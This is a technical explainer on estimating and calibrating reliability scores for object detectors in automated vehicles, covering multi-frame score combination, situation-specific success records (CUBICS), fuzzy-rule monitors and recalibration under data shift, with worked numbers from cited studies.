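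One partial remedy is to use a shift signal, such as feature distance, as another quality factor. It might respond to dirt or glare that no sensor measures, and the calibration data would show whether high values go with more errors. But adding factors indiscriminately can do harm. For natural killer cells in the blood-cell study, factors describing how densely and uniformly the cells cluster lowered the Brier score from 0.00486 to 0.00438, while a factor based on percentile ranks raised it to 0.00588. The extra factors brought no improvement for B cells and T cells, which the networks already identified very accurately.

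## Scores for several frames of the same object

An automated car plans around objects that stay in view for seconds, such as a pedestrian at the kerb or a speed-limit sign. A tracker matches the detections of each object across frames and keeps one running estimate of what and where it is. To score that estimate, the developer has to combine evidence from many frames, and the score depends on whether the errors in those frames are independent.

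### How long a miss lasts

A tracker can bridge a short gap in the detections but not a long one. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Their detector missed an object in the area ahead in about 23% of frames, and in their safety argument they cautiously treat each of those misses as a crash. If the misses were independent, a run of 14 would have a probability of $0.23^{14}$, or about one in a billion. The true risk lies between these extremes and can't be determined from the miss rate alone.

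Simulations also suggest that the length of a gap in detection matters more than the average miss rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. More frequent detection prevented more collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, while the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a simulated highway led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The vehicle reappeared before the collisions, but the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

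### Why errors come in runs

Suppose each of two frames has an error probability of 0.1. The probability that both are wrong is 0.01 if the errors are independent and 0.1 if they are fully dependent. In general, with an error probability $e$ for each frame and a correlation $\rho$ between the errors,

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = e^2+\rho\,e(1-e).$$

Fog creates such a correlation because neighbouring frames share the same weather. In the earlier example, the detector made errors in 2% of clear frames and 20% of foggy ones, or 11% overall. Even if errors are independent within each kind of weather, the detector is wrong on both of two neighbouring frames 2.0% of the time, whereas multiplying the overall rates gives 1.2%. Using a separate error rate for fog removes this part of the dependence. Dirt on the lens or a coat that blends into the background can still cause errors in every frame.

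*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) adds a hidden property to each tracked object, which says whether the detector can currently find it. This property follows a Markov chain, so its next value depends only on its present one. A simpler version applies the chain to the misses themselves. If the overall miss rate is 0.1 and a miss follows a miss with probability $m$, the next $k$ frames are all misses with probability $0.1\,m^{k-1}$:

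| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Two misses in a row | 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.01 | $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.0055 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| 1 (fully dependent) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The developer has to estimate $m$ from recorded sequences, preferably for each condition. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception, lets the formula linking single-frame errors to dangerous sequences vary with conditions such as rain. Rain could lengthen the gaps without changing the average miss rate.

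Using frames further apart in time would reduce the dependence but make it harder to match the same object across frames. In *How To Make Your Cell Tracker Say "I dunno!"* (2025), a study of tracking cells under a microscope, most uncorrected methods became less well calibrated as the time between frames grew.

### Four rules for combining scores

Groß and colleagues, whose wrapper for single images appeared in the previous section, also compared rules for a series of images of one traffic sign. The car takes a majority vote over its readings so far, and the most recent reading breaks a tie. With $u_i$ for the error probability of frame $i$, three simple rules for the error probability of the vote are

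$$\text{product: } \prod_i u_i, \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i u_i, \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_i u_i.$$

Suppose the car reads a sign as 50, 50, 80, 50 and 50 km/h, with error probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The product is one in a million, the minimum is 0.02 and the maximum is 0.20.

If errors are independent, the product of the frames' error probabilities is the probability that every reading is wrong, but the vote can be wrong even when one reading is right. With two frames, any disagreement is a tie that goes to the second reading, so the vote always matches that reading. If each frame has a 10% chance of error, the vote does too, while the product is 1%. With three such frames, the vote is wrong between 1.9% and 2.8% of the time, depending on how often the wrong readings agree, while the product is 0.1%.

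Taking the minimum across frames tends to select estimates that are too low, so it is safe only if there are none. Taking the maximum avoids this problem but loses the benefit of seeing the sign several times.

The fourth rule is a time-series wrapper. It uses a decision tree with error rates from counted cases, like the basic wrapper, and adds four features to the quality factors of the current frame:

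| Feature | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement ratio | Share of readings that match the current vote | 0.8 |
| Length | Number of frames so far | 5 |
| Distinct outcomes | Number of different readings so far | 2 |
| Cumulative certainty | Sum of $1-u_i$ over the readings that match the vote | 3.78 |

This rule doesn't require independence. If signs with an agreement ratio of 0.8 are often misread, the counts in that leaf of the tree will reflect it.

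### The traffic-sign experiment

Groß and colleagues split 1,307 recordings of a car approaching a sign into training, calibration and test sets, added the simulated defects described earlier, and tested on series of ten images. Majority voting reduced the error rate from 7.89% for single images to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% at the tenth image. Part of the improvement at the tenth image comes from the sign looking larger as the car approaches, which makes single-image predictions more accurate even without voting.

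In the table, unexplained variance and unreliability mean the same as in the comparison of decision trees, and lower values are better. The second row uses the vote but keeps the error estimate for the current image alone.

| Method | Brier score | Unexplained variance | Unreliability | From underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 0.0661 | 0.0651 | 0.0009 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, current estimate | 0.0498 | 0.0487 | 0.0011 | 0.000039 |
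| Vote, product | 0.0490 | 0.0434 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, minimum | 0.0481 | 0.0466 | 0.0015 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0488 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0346 | 0.0010 | 0.0 |

The product was badly overconfident, and nearly all of its unreliability came from underestimating errors. The minimum was slightly overconfident. The maximum almost never underestimated errors on average, but it had the worst Brier score of the methods that use the vote. A developer who compared only Brier scores would prefer the product to the maximum, although the product is far more dangerous.

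The time-series wrapper did best, but slightly more than half of the improvement from 0.0661 to 0.0356 came from the vote, which made the readings more accurate. The fair baseline for the wrapper is therefore the second row, 0.0498. The agreement ratio alone lowered the score to 0.0370, which accounts for most of the remaining improvement. Adding cumulative certainty lowered it to 0.0356, and the other two features gave no further improvement. Agreement is less informative when one defect affects the whole series, because a network that misreads a dirty sign the same way ten times has an agreement ratio of 1.

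The 0.72% error bound from the previous section, which applied to 65.9% of cases, came from this wrapper. The lowest bound for single images was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases. Neither bound accounts for the dependence between images.

The calibration and test images also shared the same pool of simulated weather and defects, and Groß and colleagues left out the part of the wrapper that checks scope. The experiment therefore doesn't test how the wrapper responds to an unseen shift. The developer's data also identified which images showed the same sign. On the road, a tracker that confuses two neighbouring signs would combine readings from both in one vote.

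### Newer work on tracking and detection

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests whether using several frames helps to detect when a laser-scanner object detector has missed an object. Its monitor summarises the detector's internal features in each frame with statistics such as the mean and maximum, and a small network combines four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. On 150 scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes, the monitor ranked a frame with a missed object above one without a miss with probability 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using a single frame. When set to catch 95% of the frames with misses, the four-frame version raised false alarms on 75.9% of the other frames, and the single-frame version on 81.8%.

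This gain is small, and the reported spread covers only repeated training runs, not the choice of scenes. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the second frame. In a version that used more of the detector's layers, two frames raised the ranking probability from 0.679 to 0.694, and eight frames raised it only to 0.697. The monitor also predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as current ones. That may be partly because a detector that misses an object now is likely to still miss it half a second later.

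Averaging a score over several frames doesn't help if the score is misleading. The detector's highest confidence in a frame was worse than guessing at ranking misses (0.436), probably because frames with misses contain more objects and so more chances of a confident detection. Averaging this confidence over four frames lowered the result to 0.423.

Trackers can also use earlier frames to correct the detector. A detector's confidence can flicker between nearly identical images. *COVTrack++* (2026) addresses this by raising the confidence of weak detections that match a tracked object. This can close gaps in a track, but the raised confidence already includes evidence from earlier frames, so multiplying it by the scores from those frames would count that evidence twice.

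Good tracking doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. *CANMOT* (2026) compares squared tracking errors with the tracker's own uncertainty estimates. The ratio should average 9 because the tracker estimates nine quantities. The best version averaged 20.4, so its errors were typically about 1.5 times as large as its uncertainty estimates implied. Other versions averaged between about 1,900 and 7,500. In *CalibTrack* (2026), which tracks pedestrians with several cameras, better average calibration did not necessarily produce better tracking.

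These tests concern an object's position, but a car also needs the probability that the object exists. *Probabilistic Trajectory GOSPA* (Xia, García-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that includes both. It separates errors in the existence probability from position errors, missed objects, false tracks and switches between tracks, but the paper evaluates it only on simulated data.

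A developer can also avoid modelling the dependence between frames by treating each trajectory as one case. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, using the largest scaled error from each recorded trajectory. With 99 recorded trajectories, there is at least a 95% probability that every scaled error in a new trajectory will be within the 95th smallest of these values. The frames within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way, but the new trajectory must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A first drive in fog after 99 in clear weather would violate that assumption.

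### Steady scores and sudden changes

The simplest way to steady a score that jumps from frame to frame is to average it over time, for example with

$$s_t=(1-\lambda)\,s_{t-1}+\lambda\,e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the error probability for the current frame and $s_t$ is the smoothed value. A smaller $\lambda$ gives a steadier score but a slower response. At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, with independent noise in each frame, the trade-off is:

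| $\lambda$ | Time to show 90% of a sudden rise | Distance travelled | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 s | 6 m | 58% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 s | 15 m | 33% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 s | 31 m | 23% |

If the noise in neighbouring frames is dependent, smoothing removes less of it and the delay stays the same.

Longer votes have a similar drawback. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. Requiring two alarms in three steps caught 76% of the inconsistent plans, and 54% of the resulting alarms were correct. Requiring three alarms in five steps lowered these figures to 68% and 47%. The evidence is weak because the test included only 25 inconsistent plans. A possible explanation for the drop is that a driving model may replan every tenth of a second, so older alarms can refer to plans it has already replaced.

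A tunnel is a hard case because the light changes so quickly. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021) reports brightness changes of up to 120 dB, a factor of a million on the scale normally used for cameras. The exit may be worse than the entrance. In the tunnel tested in *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026), the light faded gradually at the entrance and caused no disruption, but the sudden brightness at the exit consistently challenged the camera's exposure control. *JOCA* (2025) found that exposure control based only on the previous image often saturated the picture when the light changed abruptly.

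The student-built car in *Zeus* (2020) shows why neither a score that changes slowly between frames nor one that changes quickly is always right. Before entering a 10-metre tunnel, the car detected green traffic lights on the other side. Inside, the camera adjusted to the darkness and overexposed the scene outside, and the car slowed down unnecessarily. A score that relied heavily on earlier frames would have kept the car moving, even if the lights had turned red in the meantime.

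The simple rules of Groß and colleagues would handle the tunnel badly. Within one track, the product and the minimum can never rise, so a series of clear images before the tunnel would keep the estimated error probability low inside it. The maximum rises immediately but can't fall again until the track ends. The time-series wrapper's agreement ratio changes slowly and is still 95% after 20 matching readings and one different one. The wrapper could respond at once to the current image's darkness, but the experiment kept darkness constant within each series, so it didn't test this.

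Another approach discards old evidence when it conflicts with new evidence. In *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020), Griebel, Müller and colleagues check whether a tracker's assumptions about sensor noise match its measurements. Their method keeps a short record of the last 35 measurements and a longer record of earlier ones. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it deletes the longer record. This raises the evidence uncertainty, the part of the assessment left open because there are few measurements, until new ones accumulate. In simulation, the method detected sudden jumps in noise after a small delay. A later version, *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022), could also detect a wrong assumption about how often the sensor finds the object.

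Some delay is unavoidable if the only evidence is how often readings disagree with the track. Suppose 2% of readings disagree in normal light and 20% do so after a tunnel exit. Each disagreement multiplies the odds that conditions have changed by 10, and each agreement multiplies them by 0.82. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, they take about 23 frames on average to become even after the exit, or 2.3 seconds at ten frames a second. A light sensor could detect the same change in a single frame.

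Any deliberately slow recovery after a disturbance belongs in the rule that sets the car's speed, not in the score. The developer could make the score respond faster by including the time since the last large change in brightness among the wrapper's quality factors. The first second after a tunnel exit would then have its own error bound, which would require recordings of many different exits.

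## Separate reliability records for each driving situation

A developer may have thousands of labelled examples from clear days but only a handful from rare driving situations, such as fog at dawn. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that records a model's successes and failures separately for each situation, measures how much evidence each record contains, and then combines the records into an overall score.

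### Counting successes and failures

The developer first chooses the dimensions of the context and lists the possible values of each. A situation is one combination of values. For example, rain (yes or no), wind (low or high) and time of day (day or night) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. In CUBICS, the developer sets the situations in advance from the description of the ODD, whereas the decision tree in an uncertainty wrapper learns its groups from the model's errors.

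For each situation, the developer counts successes $r$ and failures $s$. With a pedestrian detector, every labelled person is one trial, which succeeds if the detector finds the person. CUBICS then uses subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning that keeps track of missing evidence, to turn the counts into three numbers that add up to 1:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

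Here $b$ is the belief that the detector will find a person, $d$ is the disbelief and $u$ is the evidence uncertainty. The prior weight $W$, usually 2, sets how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. The expected recall is

$$E=b+a\,u=\frac{r+aW}{r+s+W},$$

where the base rate $a$ is the recall that the developer assumes before seeing any evidence, usually 0.5. $E$ is a reliability score for a person who is present, and $1-E$ is the probability that the detector misses them.

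These formulas describe a Beta distribution, the standard way to represent uncertainty about an unknown probability, with parameters $r+aW$ and $s+(1-a)W$. With the usual settings, $E$ equals $(r+1)/(r+s+2)$. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is Laplace's rule of succession. The statistics are therefore old, and Herd, Kelly and Trapp don't claim otherwise, but their notation also shows directly how much of a score comes from the prior.

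The first test of the method was a simulation with the eight situations above and 5,000 trials. The estimates converged on the true success rates but stayed less certain in rare situations. This mainly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulated outcomes were independent, each situation had a fixed error rate, and the method was always given the correct situation.

The second test used YOLOv12, a newer detector from the same family as those in earlier sections, trained and tested on BDD100K. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 people and missed 17. With $W=2$, belief is 5/24, disbelief is 17/24 and evidence uncertainty is 2/24, so the expected recall is $0.208+0.5\times0.083=0.25$. The last column of the table gives a lower bound that the true recall exceeds with 95% probability under the Beta distribution.

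| Record | Found | Missed | Belief | Evidence uncertainty | Expected recall | 95% likely to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.653 | 0.648 |
| People, clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.650 | 0.638 |
| People, rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.005 | 0.581 | 0.54 |
| People, fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.12 |
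| Trucks, fog at night | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.03 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 does not show how poorly the detector performs in rain and fog. It is also slightly above the recall on clear days, so recall must be higher still in some other situations.

### The overall score

To get an overall recall, CUBICS weights each situation $s_i$ by the probability $E(s_i)$ that it occurs:

$$E(\text{found})=\sum_i E(s_i)\,E(\text{found}\mid s_i).$$

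Suppose a car encounters 90% of pedestrians on clear days, 9% on rainy nights and 1% in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall recall is then 0.64. In a foggy autumn with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, it falls to 0.56. The developer can calculate the new figure by changing these weights, without repeating the test. The weights must be shares of pedestrians rather than of driving time, because hours on an empty motorway add few pedestrians.

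In the BDD100K test, the weighted and pooled estimates of recall were both 0.653 because they came from the same mix of weather. The evidence uncertainty was 0.00174 for the weighted estimate, about 21 times the 0.000081 for the pooled one. The ratio was about 15 for bicycles, 25 for cars and 21 for trucks. Herd and colleagues interpret the difference as uncertainty that pooling hides.

Much of the gap comes from how the method counts. A situation with $n_i$ of the $N$ people has an evidence uncertainty of about $2/n_i$ and a weight of about $n_i/N$, so it contributes about $2/N$ to the average, whatever its size. With $K$ situations, the total is about $2K/N$, or $K$ times the pooled figure. Five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 situations, so the ratio would be about 15 even if the detector performed identically in all of them. Uncertainty about how often each situation occurs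 adds to this.

Under ordinary statistics, sorting the trials into groups doesn't make the overall recall any less certain if the trials are independent and the mix of situations stays the same. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, while the CUBICS figure implies about 1.4 points, as if the test had included only 1,150 people instead of 24,650. Subjective logic is also less exact about uncertainty than about expected values. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) explains that its operators aim to reproduce the expected probabilities, and *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018) notes that the uncertainty of a combined result can depend on the order of the calculation. The factor of 21 is better read as a rough safety margin, and the records for individual situations are the more useful output.

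### Situations with little data

The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The raw recall is zero, but one miss is weak evidence, so CUBICS returns an expected recall of 0.33 with an evidence uncertainty of 0.67. Nearly all of the expected recall comes from the prior. A base rate of 0.1 would lower it to 0.07, and a base rate of 0.9 would raise it to 0.60.

Herd and colleagues tried the same two base rates on the records for people. On clear days, the expected recall changed only from 0.6499 to 0.6503. In fog at dawn or dusk, it rose 6.7 percentage points, from 0.217 to 0.283. The paper's "roughly 3%" is the change from the middle setting to either end.

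A situation without any data has an expected recall of 0.5, twice the figure for fog at dawn or dusk. If a car's planner used only the expected value, it would rely on the detector more in an untested situation than in one with a bad record. Using the lower limit in the table's last column avoids this, since the limit would be 0.05 for the untested situation and 0.12 for the fog.

Evidence from a related situation can supplement a sparse record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) does this for a car that has driven safely in winter and now drives in summer. The assessor states a few beliefs instead of choosing a single prior distribution, and the method finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. In the paper's example, the assessor wants to show that the summer failure rate is at most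 1 in 1,000 scenarios. The assessor is 80% sure that the rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 0.899, the same increase as about 120 more summer scenarios would give. Roughly eight winter scenarios therefore add as much confidence as one summer scenario. Further winter evidence adds less and less because the stated beliefs limit how far it can raise the confidence.

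This method works only if the new situation is probably no harder than the old one. Evidence from dense fog at night might support a claim about thin fog at dawn. But situations with little data are often the hard ones, and a good record on clear days doesn't show that the detector is reliable in fog. The method also assumes that no failures have occurred, so it suits a whole car's collision record better than a detector that misses a third of the people in its test images.

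### When the situation is itself uncertain

A car often can't be sure which situation it is in. CUBICS handles this by splitting each observation among the possible situations. If the car believes that the weather is clear with probability 0.8 and foggy with probability 0.2, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the clear record and 0.2 to the fog record. In general,

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i+E(s_i)\ \text{ after a success},\qquad s_i \leftarrow s_i+E(s_i)\ \text{ after a failure}.$$

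This simple rule mixes good results from easy situations into the records of hard ones. Suppose a detector finds 65% of people in clear weather and 25% in fog, and that 100 of the next 10,000 people are in fog. A weather classifier gives fog a probability of 5% in clear frames and 95% in foggy ones. The fog record collects 495 trials' worth of evidence from clear weather and only 95 from fog. Its recall comes out at 0.59 instead of 0.25 and its evidence uncertainty at 0.003 instead of 0.020, so the record looks better and more certain than it should.

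Even a perfectly calibrated classifier doesn't prevent the leak. Among frames where it correctly gives fog a 20% chance, the detector finds 57% of people overall, and the rule enters that 57% in the fog record. The rule doesn't use the outcome as evidence about the weather. Since misses are more common in fog, Bayes' rule would assign 35% of each miss to fog but only 9% of each success. This calculation requires estimates of recall in each kind of weather, but the developer can start with rough ones and refine them repeatedly.

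It may be easier to define the situation by what the car measures, for example "frames that the weather classifier labels as fog". The same classifier would then choose the record during testing and on the road, so the measured error rate would already include the effect of its mistakes. That rate would no longer apply if the classifier started to make different mistakes, for instance after a camera change. Defining the situation this way also doesn't help if the classifier can't recognise fog at all, as with the camera-based estimators of Taylor and colleagues.

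Herd and colleagues tested mislabelled context by moving up to half of the clear-day results into the records for snowy nights and for fog at dawn or dusk. The snowy-night record changed moderately because it already held plenty of evidence, while the fog record was much more sensitive. Their formulas give these values for fog:

| Share of clear-day results moved to fog | Expected recall | Evidence uncertainty |
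|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.001 |

Moving 1% of the results doubles the expected recall. Mislabelled context leads to false confidence, most of all in the situations with the least data, because $u=W/(r+s+W)$ can only fall as a record gains evidence, whether or not the evidence belongs there. The paper instead says that evidence uncertainty increases with mislabelling, and concludes that the main harm is a loss of detail rather than false confidence.

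### Testing the assumptions

CUBICS assumes that the error rate is constant within each situation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) limits models with this assumption to an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. "Fog at dawn or dusk" is probably too broad to meet that requirement, because fog density and the height of the sun can both change a great deal within it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that these two affected detection more than any other weather parameter it varied. BDD100K's labels don't include severity, so they can't separate thin fog from thick. Herd and colleagues mention a similar problem with dark clothing at night, where misses may cluster without the record showing it. They add that missing a nearby pedestrian matters more than missing a distant one, though each counts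 as one failure.

The formulas also assume that people in the same image are independent trials, which matters most for the paper's main example. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) counted 13 foggy images in the BDD100K validation set. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) lists 7 of them at night and 5 by day, which leaves one for dawn or dusk. With these labels, all 22 people in the fog record must have been in one image.

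If the 22 people in the photograph were independent trials, 5 successes and 17 failures would leave only a 0.5% probability that the true recall is above one half. One photograph can't support such a claim, since its 22 people may have been unusually far away or partly hidden behind each other. If outcomes within an image have a correlation $\rho$, then $n$ people count as about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 22 people to about 7 and raises the evidence uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.22. With full correlation, they count as one observation, as the missed truck does. The case for Herd and colleagues' advice to collect more data in fog is therefore even stronger than it appears from their figures.

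Consecutive frames of the same pedestrian are also dependent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this kind of dependence by treating the chance of a failure right after another failure as a second unknown, separate from the overall failure rate. A simpler fix, as with the wrapper's error bounds, is to count each encounter once.

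When CUBICS calculates the weights by estimating weather and time of day separately and multiplying the results, it also assumes that the two are independent. Among the BDD100K validation images with clear, overcast, rainy or snowy weather, about 15% are overcast and 48% were taken at night. Independence would predict about 590 images of overcast nights, but there are 18. This may be partly because people labelling an image can hardly see clouds in the dark. The BDD100K test probably avoided this error by counting combinations directly, since the overall recall would otherwise be unlikely to match the pooled recall so exactly. A developer can do the same by treating weather and time of day as one dimension.

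That remedy becomes impractical as dimensions are added, because the number of situations is the product of the number of values in each dimension. Twelve yes-or-no dimensions already make 4,096 situations. If the 24,650 people in the test were spread evenly among them, each situation would have about 6 people and an evidence uncertainty of 0.25. Real data are much less even. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* required at least 200 images and 500 people per group for its study of person detection, and only three of the six combinations of road type and day or night it considered met the requirement. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical situations, in which a sparse combination such as snow at dusk could use evidence from a broader record for snow. The list of situations also has to be complete, since the overall score does not account for conditions missing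 from the list.

### Updating the records from the road

Herd and colleagues intend the records to grow with field data, for example from a detector that runs in a car without controlling it. Someone still has to establish which people the detector missed, whereas their tests relied on simulated outcomes and labelled images. Field reports may also omit details needed for the records, such as whether a failure was a false alarm or a miss. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) argues that any claim based on such reports should account for this uncertainty, and derives cautious bounds that do so.

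Long records respond slowly to change. Suppose a software update halves the detector's recall on clear days, from 0.65 to 0.325. After 400 more people, the CUBICS record would still show 0.62, because the 4,242 older results outweigh the new ones. The method gives all past evidence equal weight, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested a related method with a faster rule on a traffic-cone detector in the CARLA simulator. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. While the simulated car drives, the method checks windows of ten frames and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. It adds the new counts in the usual way, then applies an extra penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. Confidence therefore drops immediately when violations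 occur and recovers slowly.

They describe this rule as deliberately non-Bayesian. The penalty makes sense as an alarm for engineers, but the penalized score no longer estimates how often the detector succeeds, so it shouldn't serve as a reliability score. They also suggest discounting old evidence over time. This would raise the evidence uncertainty of a record that receives no new data, and the score would still estimate how often the detector succeeds.

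### Learning readable rules

CUBICS depends on the developer to choose useful situations, while the fuzzy-rule monitor of Salvi and colleagues learns them from the data. Trapp worked on both methods. *Adaptively Managing Reliability of Machine Learning Perception under Changing Operating Conditions* (Salvi, Weiß and Trapp, 2023) describes an earlier version of the monitor, which used what it learned about the conditions to adapt the perception system during operation.

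The 2025 monitor describes each image by its weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and clearness, and by whether it is blurry or has low contrast. It groups similar images into "dataclouds", each with a typical example called a prototype. An image with conditions $o$ belongs to datacloud $k$, with prototype $p_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$, to the degree

$$\mu_k(o)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert o-p_k\rVert^2/\sigma_k^2}.$$

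The degree is 0.5 at one spread from the prototype and 0.2 at two. Each datacloud has an if-then rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something when conditions resemble the prototype. The monitor learns from one image at a time. It predicts whether the detector has made an error, then updates the matching datacloud or creates a new one if none matches. A developer who changes the detector can continue training the monitor without starting again.

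Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 BDD100K images and the errors the YOLOv5 detector made on them. It found ten dataclouds and rated two as unreliable. Both had city streets as prototypes, one on a dark, clear night and the other on an overcast day. They turned the other eight into a written ODD in the format of ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs. It allows clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather on city streets and highways at any time of day, with the two unreliable dataclouds as exceptions. The monitor's main attraction is that an engineer can read and question this list. But each exception lists only its prototype's exact brightness, contrast and clearness, so the written version doesn't show how far the excluded region extends.

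The monitor did much worse at catching errors. Salvi and colleagues compared it with four other monitors on about 2,285 validation images within the written ODD. An error means the detector missed an object. The first three columns are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors not caught | False alarms | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
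| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 47% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 48% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 55% |

The fuzzy monitor raised the fewest false alarms because it hardly raised any alarms, and it caught only about 4% of the images with errors. In a second comparison, only hazardous misses counted. These made up about 0.5% of images, or roughly 11, and the fuzzy monitor caught none of them. The neural network caught most of them but also raised false alarms on 77% of all images. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do.

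Salvi and colleagues say the gain is small because the written ODD already restricts the detector to conditions where it is reliable. But the detector missed at least one object in about 41% of the images within that ODD, so many errors were left to catch. The comparison is also uneven. Errors caught and errors not caught should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

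The dataclouds could still help a developer choose situations for CUBICS, because they include brightness and contrast, which weather labels leave out. The developer could count the detector's errors on new images in each datacloud and replace the verdict "reliable" with an error rate and an evidence uncertainty.

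## Keeping scores calibrated when the data shift

Basing a reliability score on the network's own confidence takes the least extra computation, because the car already computes that confidence. It is often too high, so after training, developers correct it with a small formula fitted to labelled examples that were not in the training data. This correction is usually called recalibration.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, turns a raw score $s$ into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Temperature scaling, which became popular in 2017, divides all of a network's logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

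$$\text{Platt: } \hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{As+B}},\qquad \text{temperature: } \hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The developer chooses $A$ and $B$, or $T$, to make the labelled examples as likely as possible. For example, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top class has a confidence of 0.94. Setting $T=2$ lowers this to 0.74 without changing the top class. A third method, isotonic regression, can fit any rising step curve instead of a fixed shape, but needs more data.

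### How the bins affect the calibration error

The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over bins, is the usual test of a recalibrated score. Its value depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.82, of which 90 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.88, of which 80 are right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the error is zero. With two bins that meet at 0.85, the gap in each is 0.08, so the error is 0.08.

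Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because chance alone produces gaps in them. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 shows an average gap of 0.07 in a bin of ten predictions and 0.008 in a bin of 1,000. A small set of foggy images will therefore tend to look worse calibrated than a large set of clear ones, even if the scores are equally well calibrated. A fair comparison needs the same bins and the same number of predictions for both sets.

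### Why a map from clear weather fails elsewhere

A recalibration map records how often predictions at each confidence were right in the calibration data. That frequency can change even if the detector doesn't. Suppose 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.6 contain a person and the rest contain a post, so the odds are 4 to 1. On a country road where people are a quarter as common relative to posts, the odds at the same confidence fall to 1 to 1, so the map should return 50% but still returns 80%.

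Fog can also cause the opposite error, making the stated probabilities too low. Taylor and colleagues used boosted decision trees to fit a more elaborate map, based on each box's score, size, position and neighbours, to 21,831 training images from BDD100K. The calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points on other BDD100K images, but in the real fog images of DAWN, about 17% of the boxes with a stated probability near 9.1% held a real object. Fog probably lowers the scores of real objects, so more of them fall among the low-scoring boxes, though the two datasets also differ in cameras and labels. Because the map can be wrong in either direction, a fixed safety margin doesn't correct it.

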